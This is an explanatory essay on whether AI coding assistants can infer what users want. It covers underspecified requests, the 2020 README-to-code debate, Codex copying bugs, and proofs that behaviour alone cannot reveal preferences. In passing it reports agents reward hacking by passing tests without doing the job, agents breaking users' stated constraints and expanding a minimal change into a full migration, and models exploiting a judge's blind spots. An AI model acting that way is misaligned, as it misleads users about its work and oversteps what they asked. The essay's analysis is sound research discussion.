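# Can AI coding assistants learn to infer what their users want? Present limitation or problem of specification

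## What a coding assistant has to guess, and the two claims about it

An AI coding assistant writes or changes software when a user asks for it in ordinary language. One that also runs commands and edits files on its own is usually called an agent. Users tend to give these systems incomplete instructions, and the assistant often fills in the rest wrongly. The difference between what a user wanted and what the assistant took the user to want is the intent-inference gap. People who build and study assistants disagree about its cause. Some think language models are still learning to infer intent. Others think that a vague request does not contain enough information to recover what the user wants, however good the model.

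### One request

Suppose a developer who maintains a web application for invoices types "Add CSV export" to her assistant. CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain-text format for tables that any spreadsheet program can open. She has not said which screen should get the button, whether the file should hold every invoice or only those that match the filter she has set, or whether the columns should follow the table on screen or the one in the database. She also has not said which employees may download the file. In countries that write decimals with a comma, spreadsheets often expect semicolons between the values instead of commas. An export of two million rows will probably time out if the server builds the file while the browser waits. A customer name that begins with an equals sign can run as a formula when a colleague opens the file.

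Nearly every combination of answers satisfies her three words, so the instruction is underspecified, meaning that several materially different programs would satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds to this definition that the omitted requirements must be essential. The exact shade of the button doesn't count if nobody cares about it.

Programmers have long relied on other people's libraries after reading little more than a short description. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* sees the same problem in reverse with AI, since the programmer used to guess how the library behaves and now the machine guesses what the programmer wants. In *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) used "Write a TODO app" as their example of a request that leaves the assistant guessing. They proposed that the assistant first describe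 the app it plans to write, so that the user can correct the description before the assistant writes the app.

Real requests are underspecified in much the same way. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) classified the contents of 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In 88%, the user gave only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a little context such as a link or a date. About 5% stated the behaviour the user wanted after a bug fix, or the reason for a new feature. Most users left these details out even though real prompts in the collection were fairly long, averaging 1,427 characters.

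### Instruction, intention and interest

"What the user wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, listed six targets that a designer might set for an AI system:

1. Instructions: it does what I tell it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what I mean.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what my behaviour suggests I prefer.
4. Informed preferences: it does what I would want if I were rational and informed.
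5. Interest or well-being: it does what is best for me, objectively speaking.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Most of the argument about coding assistants concerns the differences between a user's instruction, intention and interest, meaning what is good for the user. If a developer asks for a file of comma-separated invoices, any such file carries out her instruction, but she may intend something narrower, such as a file that her accountant can import. Suppose the file she has in mind includes her customers' bank details, and she plans to email it to someone outside the firm. An assistant that infers her intention perfectly will produce a file that gets her into trouble, because her interest differs from both what she asked for and what she intended.

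Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the "instruction-intention gap", but that alignment requires more than closing it, because intentions can themselves be irrational, misinformed or harmful. He favours aligning AI with values, in the form of principles that leave room for the user's direction but set limits on it. An assistant that serves the user's interests may be wrong about them, and it takes a decision away from the person who has to live with the result. Gabriel's account partly addresses these problems, since he counts autonomy as part of well-being. An assistant that warned the developer about the bank details and then let her choose would respect both her interests and her autonomy.

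Gabriel notes that inferring preferences from behaviour may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. This is a problem for revealed preferences, which otherwise seem the most convenient target for an engineer because behaviour produces data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats his list for assistants and warns that preferences may be misinformed or harmful, or may have adapted to poor circumstances.

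Evidence about these targets is very uneven. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions but considered only instructions and intentions, because they judged that chat logs cannot reliably support conclusions about preferences, interests or values. A log can show a developer complaining that the assistant misunderstood her, but finding out whether the finished software helped her requires experiments that follow users beyond the conversation.

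### Where the missing information is

Some of what the developer left out is in the project, where an assistant that looks can find it, though the developer may not know it herself. For example, the application may already export PDF files with a permission check that the new export should reuse, and its settings may specify semicolons. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stated requirements (what the software must do according to the instruction) from true requirements (everything it must do for the task to succeed, stated or not). In the paper's running example, a user asks for a module that retries payments after a timeout, but the request logs show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through. The logs, rather than the user's own knowledge, provide the evidence that the true requirements include charging each order exactly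 once.

Other facts are known only to the user. The project's files may not mention the accountant's import program, for example. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both readings are sensible, and if nothing else in the project uses the function yet, only the user can say which one she meant.

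The user may also not have decided what she wants. If the developer has never asked herself whether cancelled invoices belong in the export, she has no intention on that point for anyone to discover. In a footnote, Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are typically partial plans that people fill in as they go. Programmers seem to work this way. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers refined their requests turn by turn, often changing direction after seeing the agent's output.

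Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that the assistant could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added afterwards from what had already happened in the session. I would not take this to mean that half of all omissions could be inferred at the outset.

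The annotators counted errors and test results that appeared along the way among the evidence. They also knew what the user went on to ask, which makes any inference look easier. The other 48% must include both facts that only the user knew and matters still undecided, and the annotation does not separate the two.

Kim and colleagues took 381 tasks from two standard benchmarks, whose descriptions are long and well organised, and shortened the descriptions to match the pattern of real requests without changing the tasks. The success rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by about 8 points, whereas steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's environment made no measurable difference. This is plausibly because an agent can work out how to reproduce a bug by running the code, but cannot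 learn that way what fix the user would accept. The modest average drop suggests that models can still work from short requests, but the tasks come from well-known open-source projects that the models may have seen in training, so the drop could be larger on private code.

An assistant can know what a user wants and still not pursue it, so missing information does not explain every failure. Tang and colleagues collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or pushed back. In 38% of them, the agent had broken a constraint that the developer had stated. One developer wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. It is unclear from the logs whether the model lost track of the constraint or gave something else more weight. A clearer case is reward hacking, in which the assistant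 makes the tests pass, as a measurable proxy for what the user wants, without doing what the tests were written to check. Better guessing about intent would not fix these failures, so a count of everything that annoys users will overstate the intent-inference gap.

### Guessing as estimation

An assistant that has to guess is in effect estimating P(intent | instruction, project): the probability that the user wants a particular thing, given her words and whatever the assistant can find in the project. Bayes' rule breaks this into two factors:

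P(intent | instruction, project) ∝ P(instruction | intent, project) × P(intent | project)

The factor on the far right is how common each wish is among people with a project like this one. The other is how likely a person with that wish would be to phrase the request this way, so what the request leaves out is also evidence. Someone who needs an unusual column order will often mention it, so a bare "Add CSV export" makes the ordinary order more probable, though not certain, since people also leave out what seems obvious to them. A language model need not do this calculation explicitly, but the formula is the standard for judging its guesses and those of any other guesser.

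Suppose 100 users send a coding assistant the same request, "Add CSV export". Seventy want format A, twenty want B and ten want C. If the assistant sees only the instruction and cannot ask questions, it has no way to tell these users apart. Its best policy is to deliver A every time, which fails 30 users. Picking formats at random in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 would be worse, satisfying 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 users on average and failing 46.

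Suppose the assistant can now read a setting in each project, such as the one that controls how the application writes decimals. This setting splits the users into two groups.

| Project setting | Users | Want A | Want B | Want C | Best guess | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal point | 72 | 68 | 2 | 2 | A | 4 |
| Decimal comma | 28 | 2 | 18 | 8 | B | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 | | 14 |

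The least possible number of failures has fallen from 30 to 14. In general, if users are grouped by what the evidence can tell apart, the lowest achievable error rate is one minus the share of all users who hold the most common wish in their group. Here that is 1 − (0.72 × 68/72 + 0.28 × 18/28) = 0.14. This is the irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains even when an ideal guesser has used all the information available to it.

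The minimum number of failures is "irreducible" only relative to the information available. If a second file in the project separated the eight users who want C from the eighteen who want B, the minimum would fall again. A better model can therefore help by finding more of the evidence and by drawing the right conclusion from it, while a poor one might fail 40 users where 14 was possible. But no model can distinguish two users who want different things when their words and projects give the same evidence, and neither can a human programmer, who would fail the same 14 users given the same material.

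A clarifying question gives the assistant new information and could eliminate the failures if every user knew the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes users' ability to answer an assistant's questions as poorly understood. Users who have not decided what they want do not fit in the table. The assistant would have to predict their future decision, and the first file it shows them may well influence that decision.

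### The two claims

Each side of the disagreement has a strong and a weak form, and they differ on what should happen as models improve. The natural baseline is a full-specification control, in which researchers give the assistant the same task with every requirement written down. If the assistant succeeds with the full specification but fails on the short request, its programming ability is not the problem.

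| Claim | What it holds | What should happen as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Present limitation, strong | A capable enough model will recover what users want from ordinary short requests | Results on short requests catch up with the full-specification control |
| Present limitation, weak | Much of today's gap comes from evidence that assistants had, or could have found, and did not use | The gap closes wherever the project holds the answer |
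| Problem of specification, strong | No model can recover what a user wants from a vague request, still less what is good for them | The gap stays roughly as it is until users supply more |
| Problem of specification, weak | Part of what is missing lies with the user or does not exist yet | The gap narrows, then levels off above zero |

The two weak forms are compatible, and both are true of the invented users, while both strong forms are false. Reading the project lets the assistant give 16 more of these users what they want, but 14 still don't get it. Liu and colleagues lean towards the weak version of the first claim, since they treat using project evidence as an ability to develop in the next generation of models. Lahiri argues for something like the weak version of the second when he writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He is right about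 the duplicates, but his statement is too broad to fit the payment logs.

Older results suggest how models might improve at guessing unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues left requirements out of prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, using models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The strongest of the three models did so in 44.7% of cases. The models did far better on requirements about format (70.7%) than on ones that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%). One would expect this from models that have learned what most users like, which helps users with common preferences more than those with unusual ones. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, large drops in performance were also nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

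Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that no model can infer intent perfectly with the claim that no model can infer it well enough to be useful. The first is true because two users can make the same request in the same project and want different things. The second does not follow, because usefulness depends on how much harm the errors do. Suppose a hundred users each want an export in a particular format. Writing out the format takes each user two minutes, or 200 minutes in all, and correcting a wrong export takes ten. If the assistant guesses and gets 30 exports wrong, corrections take 300 minutes, so the users would do better to write out the format. With 14 wrong, corrections take 140 minutes, and guessing is better even though it still fails one user in seven. This calculation assumes that users notice the errors. They will see wrong separators as soon as they open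 the file, but an export that silently omits cancelled invoices may reach the tax office before anyone notices. A few errors of that sort can do more harm than saving 200 minutes is worth.

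## The 2020 dispute over generating code from a README

A README is a text file that introduces a software project, usually by describing what the program does and how to install it. In 2020, two contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems do what people want, disagreed about a model that could write a project's code from its README. One thought such a model would come close to understanding what programmers mean, while the other thought it would inherit the old problem that a written description is a poor way to request software. They were discussing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that year and that could barely program.

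John Wentworth had opened the discussion with a post called *Alignment as a Bottleneck to Usefulness of GPT-3*. GPT-3 did badly at addition when the prompt contained a single sum, and better when the prompt began with a few solved examples. The model could evidently add, but the user had to find a prompt that made it do so. GPT-3 was trained to continue text as a human writer would, so the prompt had to be one that a human writer would probably have followed with the wanted answer. Wentworth called this the alignment problem for GPT-3. He distinguished it from capability, meaning how well the model predicts human writing, and expected alignment to limit the model's usefulness more than capability in the long run.

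### From README to code

The forum commenter John_Maxwell, whose side of the exchange is collected in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, was more optimistic. He thought Wentworth was mistaking a detail of GPT-3's interface for a deep problem, since users had to phrase everything as text to be continued only because OpenAI offered no other option. He suggested that OpenAI could instead train a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and collect users' feedback on the results.

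GitHub, a website that hosts public code, has many READMEs paired with the code they describe. Maxwell thought a system that could predict the code from the README would automate most software development. He also thought the collection of pairs would come "pretty close" to pinpointing the notion of "do what I mean". In his reading, older arguments about AI risk had assumed this was out of reach. He added that most of the machine learning methods people then had in mind were far from adequate for the task.

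Training on these pairs would estimate P(code | README), the probability that a project with this description has this code. An assistant needs a slightly different estimate, P(intent | instruction, project). A README usually describes software that already exists, so its author has decided details that an instruction like "Add CSV export" leaves unspecified. The code is also only what its author managed to write, including mistakes, and a good predictor will reproduce the common ones.

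Maxwell suggested training only on high-quality code. That would remove many of the mistakes, though someone has to decide what counts as high quality. It would not help when two projects have the same README but different code. Even a perfect predictor could then only favour the more common program, just as the ideal guesser could only favour the most common export format.

Wentworth asked readers to imagine picking a project at random, handing its README to a programmer and asking for the code. This resembles a step in the waterfall model of software development, in which someone writes a complete specification and someone else builds it in one pass, without feedback. He wrote that developers generally agree this works very badly. He offered no data, and a model may do better than the comparison suggests, since one trained on millions of projects could guess what a README usually means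 better than any single programmer. But if competent programmers fail when working from the same README, at least part of the problem lies in the README.

Maxwell replied that a user who dislikes the result can change the README and run the model again. He argued that waterfall fails because programmers are slow and expensive and clients often don't know precisely what they want until they try something. If a finished version costs nothing to produce, the client can try that instead of a prototype.

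This answers the complaint about waterfall, but it means the original README was not enough, because each change adds information the user had not supplied before. Both of them are therefore describing development with feedback, and they disagree only about how much effort the feedback takes.

Generating code may take almost no time or money, but checking it takes the user's time, and users miss errors. Suppose each version of an export is right with probability 0.7, and a user who gets a wrong one notices with probability 0.9 and asks for another. She accepts each version with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. About 4% of the exports users keep (0.03/0.73) are therefore wrong, compared with 30% if everyone kept the first version. If users notice only half of the errors, about 18% (0.15/0.85) are wrong. Cheaper generation doesn't reduce these error rates, because users don't ask for a new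 version of a file that looks right.

### Failures that better prediction would cure

Maxwell worried that "the alignment problem" was becoming a name for any difference between current systems and ideal ones. He imagined training a classifier to sort words by whether people like the things they stand for. If the classifier worked badly, he expected someone to blame the unsolved alignment problem, even if a richer numerical representation of the words would have fixed the classifier.

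Wentworth replied that his definition excluded such cases, because a failure that better general-purpose predictive power would avoid isn't an alignment failure. For a model trained to predict X, he argued, the alignment problem is whether X is what people want.

This makes part of his case true by definition. Anything that better prediction solves no longer counts as alignment, so "Better prediction will not solve alignment" has to be true. The statement therefore can't show that the intent-inference gap will persist. If a stronger model cleared up every misunderstanding between programmers and their assistants, the definition would still hold, but there would be no alignment failures left in that field.

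Wentworth predicted that the failures that remain after prediction improves would become the main obstacle, an empirical claim that could turn out false. Of the 40 invoice users whom a poor guesser might fail, 26 need only a more capable assistant, on his terms. The other 14 need the assistant to have different information, and the definition doesn't establish how common such users are in real requests.

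Wentworth also argued that some failures get worse as prediction improves, because a stronger predictor may learn the process that produces a label instead of the thing labelled. Suppose a model learns to recognise koalas from photographs labelled by people who often miss koalas half hidden by leaves. It will predict the labels better if it models the labellers, including their mistakes, than if it models koalas. Limited computing power may keep a system to the simpler concept, but Wentworth expected a system with enough computing power to model the labelling process and, in the limit, the underlying physics. He conceded that nobody knew when a real system would start modelling the labelling process.

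Maxwell answered that if two models classify every koala correctly, nothing in training favours the one that models the labellers. Engineers could keep several models that fit the data and ask people about the cases those models classify differently, or have the system act only when all the models give the same answer. Wentworth replied that the problem he had in mind was not ambiguous data but a target that can be a proxy even when the data determine it completely.

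Wentworth is right about this where labels contain consistent errors. The model of the labellers then fits the training data better, and asking the same people again repeats the errors, although better-informed people would make fewer. With code, the label might be a user's approval. If users regularly approve exports that silently omit cancelled invoices, training on approval does not reward a model for including them. How much this matters depends on how often people accept code they would reject on a closer look, and neither side had a figure for that. Paul Christiano raised the related difficulty that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, because people's choices reflect their mistakes as well as their wishes.

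### Codex and the buggy prompts

OpenAI soon built Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. One version of it powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (July 2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a new set of short Python exercises, while GPT-3 solved none.

An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on alignment. The researchers gave Codex some prompts that contained good code and others that contained subtle bugs, then ran test cases on the code it wrote next. The bugs were ones that careless programmers make, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single mistyped character. Code with such a bug compiles and often runs without an error message, but gives a wrong answer. Even when instructed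 to write correct code, Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy prompts than after the clean ones.

Larger models wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts, but the gap between their performance on clean and buggy prompts was wider. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributes the wider gap to unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the training data is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data better will also be more likely to follow bugs with more bugs.

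Chen and colleagues called this misalignment. The clean prompts had shown that Codex could write better code. They also assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise an instruction to write correct code, and inferred that it was capable of telling when a user wanted correct code. Another explanation is that Codex did worse because the input was unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that should be common there. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on their assumption about extra training.

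Later evidence from other models makes the rival explanation harder to dismiss. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on completing partly written programs. When the existing code contained a potential bug, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The paper partly attributes this to the models' most common completions staying the same with or without the bug. A model imitating a careless author would have changed its output. These models seem to have missed the bug, or detected it without finding a way around it.

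The task was harder than the one for Codex because the model had to correct a program that was already going wrong. The model's lack of ability probably explains much of this collapse, but it explains less of the Codex result, where the gap grew as the models became more capable.

Under Wentworth's definition, the widening gap is an alignment failure and the overall improvement is a gain in capability. But this is a poor example of a vague request, because the instruction asked for correct code and any human programmer would have understood that the user did not want more bugs. Codex instead used the evidence in the prompt to predict what text usually comes next.

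Developers added a stage of training in which people write good responses to instructions and rate the model's own attempts, so that the model learns to carry out a request instead of continuing the document that contains it. This removes the main reason a model would copy a user's bugs. Both experiments used models that only complete text, so they can't show how much instruction training reduced the copying.

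The change supports Maxwell's point about reusing what a model already knows. A network that can tell other animals apart needs only some further training to recognise koalas, and he expected the same to hold for more abstract concepts. Instruction training works in much this way, drawing on knowledge the model acquired from predicting text. However, Wentworth's worry about labels applies to this training too, because the responses people rate highly don't always serve them well.

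### Understanding what someone wants and acting on it

By 2023 the same disagreement had extended to the larger question of how hard alignment is. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's later model GPT-4 was evidence against one reason for thinking it hard. He was disputing the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for pessimism about alignment.

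MIRI had written at length about value identification, the problem of specifying a function that separates outcomes people value from outcomes they don't. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated it with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The objective he gave it left out other things he cared about.

Barnett observed that GPT-4 has the common sense the broom lacked. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say. He thought developers would soon be able to ask a successor model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

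He summarises MIRI as replying that the hard part was getting an AI to care about human values, and that the argument was never about whether it would understand them. On this view, GPT-4's understanding of human values is no evidence that it cares about them.

Barnett agrees that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He argues that MIRI had presented both as hard, and his quotations support him. In one, Soares writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". The quotations also show that MIRI's reply predates GPT-4, since MIRI warned in its 2017 technical agenda that a system smart enough to figure out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect this level of language ability so early.

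Barnett's argument supports the view that coding assistants can learn to infer intent. However, his evidence is informal and concerns judgements that most people share. GPT-4 can predict that a developer doesn't want an export to lose data, but it may not be able to predict whether she wants cancelled invoices included. A model that is "as good as a person" can also still make the errors a person would make with the same information.

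MIRI's distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it matters for coding too, even for readers who doubt that a language model can care about anything. Codex wrote worse code than it could when its prompt contained bugs, and today's agents break developers' explicit constraints. One way to tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or understood it and didn't follow it would be to show the agent its finished change and ask whether the change respects the instruction. If the agent correctly points out the violation, better inference of the user's intent would not have prevented it.

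Wentworth's objection about labels also applies to Barnett's proposal to use a model's judgements as a value function. A coding model trained against such a judge learns to produce whatever the judge approves. If the judge consistently misses some kind of flaw, training rewards the coding model for exploiting that error.

### The predictions in 2026

The participants made several forecasts, some only in passing. The evidence from recorded coding sessions and OpenAI's own products is enough to judge most of them roughly.

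| Prediction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wentworth: capability is the first bottleneck, and continuing on the same path will relieve it | Right. GPT-3 solved no HumanEval problems and Codex 28.8%. In May 2025 OpenAI launched an agent, also called Codex, that works on many programming tasks in parallel. |
| Wentworth: people will put much more effort into designing prompts | Right at first. Instruction training then took over part of the work, and most of the real requests that Kim and colleagues classified give little beyond the task. |
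| Wentworth: a written description without feedback is a poor interface | Right so far. First instructions were often incomplete in the sessions that Liu and colleagues had annotated. |
| John_Maxwell: OpenAI can replace text completion with something better by training on feedback | Right about the interface. He also thought a few months of work might dispose of the whole problem as Wentworth had framed it, which was too optimistic. |
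| John_Maxwell: predicting code from a README would automate most software development | Untested in that form. Agents do write software from descriptions, but they also read the project, run the code and take corrections. |
| Barnett: near-future AI will not fail dramatically on tasks like filling the cauldron | Mixed. Models cope fairly well with short requests, but agents still sometimes do far more than the user asked, as with the database change that Tang and colleagues recorded. |

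Wentworth's main forecast, that alignment would become the harder bottleneck as models passed human ability, is more difficult to judge because his reason for it has weakened. He was thinking of models that only imitate human writing. If such a model is asked for the design of a cheap fusion generator, the most likely continuation is crackpot physics or science fiction, because that is what people have written on the subject. Developers now also train coding models on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a model can get good results with a program no human would have written.

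The forecast could still be right for a different reason. Training on results works only to the extent that the tests measure what the user wants, and models sometimes pass tests without doing the job. The broken constraints that Tang and colleagues recorded also don't seem to come from a lack of information about the user, though a more capable model might avoid some of them. To find out how many are alignment failures in Wentworth's sense, researchers would have to run the same recorded requests on successive generations of models and count the failures that remain.

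## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any preferences at all, unless the observer assumes something about how that person makes decisions. The proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what someone wants from what they do. Coding assistants' detailed records of what developers accept, undo and ignore therefore cannot by themselves reveal what those developers want.

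### Policy, reward and planner

The proof uses three objects. A policy, written π, gives the person's action in every situation, where a situation can include everything that has happened so far. A reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A perfectly rational planner produces the policy that brings the most reward over time, while a real person's planner produces one that reflects how the person forgets things and underestimates risks.

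A person with reward function R and planner p behaves according to the policy p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn from watching. It still cannot work out R, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Each such pair produces exactly the observed behaviour.

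Behaviour therefore fixes only what the planner and the reward function produce together. The observer is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to name one of them. Three extreme pairs fit any behaviour:

- **Every act is wanted.** The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
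- **Nothing is wanted.** The reward function gives 0 to everything, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- **Both signs are reversed.** The reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

If a planner p and a reward function R together produce a policy π, reversing both signs gives another pair that produces the same policy. If the planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every plausible account of a person, there is an equally accurate one in which she wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes.

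An assistant that acts on the wrong account of what its user wants can serve the user badly. Regret is the difference in value between the best available course of action and the one taken. Suppose an assistant must choose between two actions, one worth 1 to the user and the other −1, without knowing which is which. Always choosing the same one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 whichever action is the good one, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an agent does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

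### A developer who skips the tests

Suppose a developer's project has an automated test suite that takes ten minutes to run, and she has merged her last 300 changes into the team's shared code without running it once. At least four explanations are consistent with her behaviour.

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Fast releases, even with an occasional bug | Picks what serves her best | Merge at once and not remind her |
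| Oversight | Software that works | Underrates trouble that comes later | Run the tests first |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | Repeats what she did before | Whatever is cheapest, since she has no stake in it |
| Self-defeat | Slow, careful releases | Picks what she likes least | Run the tests, and oppose her other choices too |

All four accounts predict that she will merge change 301 without running the tests. An assistant that scored the accounts by how well they predict her behaviour could not tell them apart, even after watching another thousand merges. Few people would take self-defeat seriously, but haste and oversight are both plausible descriptions of a programmer, and they call for opposite actions from the assistant.

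### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle would rule out explanations as contrived as self-defeat. They used a standard measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

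Any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour π also give a program for π, because one short instruction applies the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But adding a few lines to a program for π is enough to build each extreme pair. For example, the reward function on which every act is wanted only has to run the program for π and check whether the action matches. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra lines take 500, the extreme pairs take at most 1,000,500.

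Reversing a sensible account also barely changes its length, because it takes only two minus signs. Which version is shorter may depend on the programming language, and that would be an odd reason for an assistant to help a developer rather than work against her.

Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the right pair of planner and reward function, and Occam's razor would then favour that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue that penalising slow programs would not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one that treats everything the developer does before lunch as what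 they want and everything after lunch as habit.

The proof shows that a preference for simpler explanations could rule out the extreme pairs only by a small margin. The paper makes the stronger conjecture that this preference favours them over any account people would find reasonable. One argument is that a reasonable account has to put a number on every bias. In an experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people want has to separate the bias from the taste for chocolate in each case. The paper also argues that separating them requires information the behaviour does not contain, because people disagree about what counts as a bias.

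Despite these arguments, Occam's razor might still favour the right account. A long account can be the shortest one available, as the laws of physics may be for a large set of observations. If human behaviour comes from something like wants and flawed planning, describing both might be the shortest way to generate it. But nobody has shown this, and an assistant's makers could not safely rely on it.

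### Unlimited data and the model of error

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including her answers to any question. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thought researchers had made very little progress on it, even for a simple toy world.

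The difficulty comes from wanting the system to do better than the person. A perfectly accurate model of the developer who skips the tests would skip them whenever she does and write the same bugs. To improve on her, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, which is why Christiano wrote that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

He thought the error models in use were too simple. Some add random noise to the person's actions, and others assume that people choose at random but are more likely to pick better options. The developer's 300 skipped test runs are too regular for either model to explain. He doubted that a full account of human error would be easier to write than a full model of human behaviour. The usual machine learning methods cannot provide such an account, because they train a model to predict actions accurately, and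 a model can predict an action without representing whether it was a mistake.

Unlike the theorem, this argument implies only that the problem is hard, not that it is impossible to solve. Christiano accepted that inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

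In much of programming, mistakes are easy to tell from preferences. A developer who mistypes a variable's name did not want the program to crash, and an assistant can correct the typo without a theory of human irrationality. Deciding how much testing a product needs is harder, because it depends on how much the developer cares about speed, reliability and her customers' patience. As developers hand agents whole products instead of single functions, more of the agents' decisions will depend on preferences like these.

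### Watching someone in several environments

Other researchers have shown that behaviour can identify a reward function if the observer sees the person in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. An observer who sees only this maze cannot tell which is true. If the experimenter moves the walls and the agent goes to y when x is far away, y must be worth something to it, and the distances show roughly how much.

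They proved that an experimenter who can design environments freely needs surprisingly few of them to learn how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states through knockout contests in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value. The experimenter can test many states at once, so about 27 experiments are enough to value 1,024 states to within 1% of the range between worst and best.

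Inferring preferences from behaviour in a single environment is much less accurate. In simulations on mazes of 100 squares, the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points, when the most valuable square was worth 10.

No experiment can determine the scale or zero point of an agent's rewards, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless, like measuring a price in cents instead of dollars. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent wants nothing, since such an agent may do anything.

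*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the actions' values. These probabilities reveal how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. With 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. Behaviour provides only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to one. The remaining 10 represent how good it is to be in each situation, and behaviour in one environment does not determine them.

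The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent likes an action for itself or for what it leads to. Cao and colleagues showed that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments resolves this ambiguity and determines the reward function up to a constant. Watching two agents with the same reward function can also do this if they discount the future differently enough.

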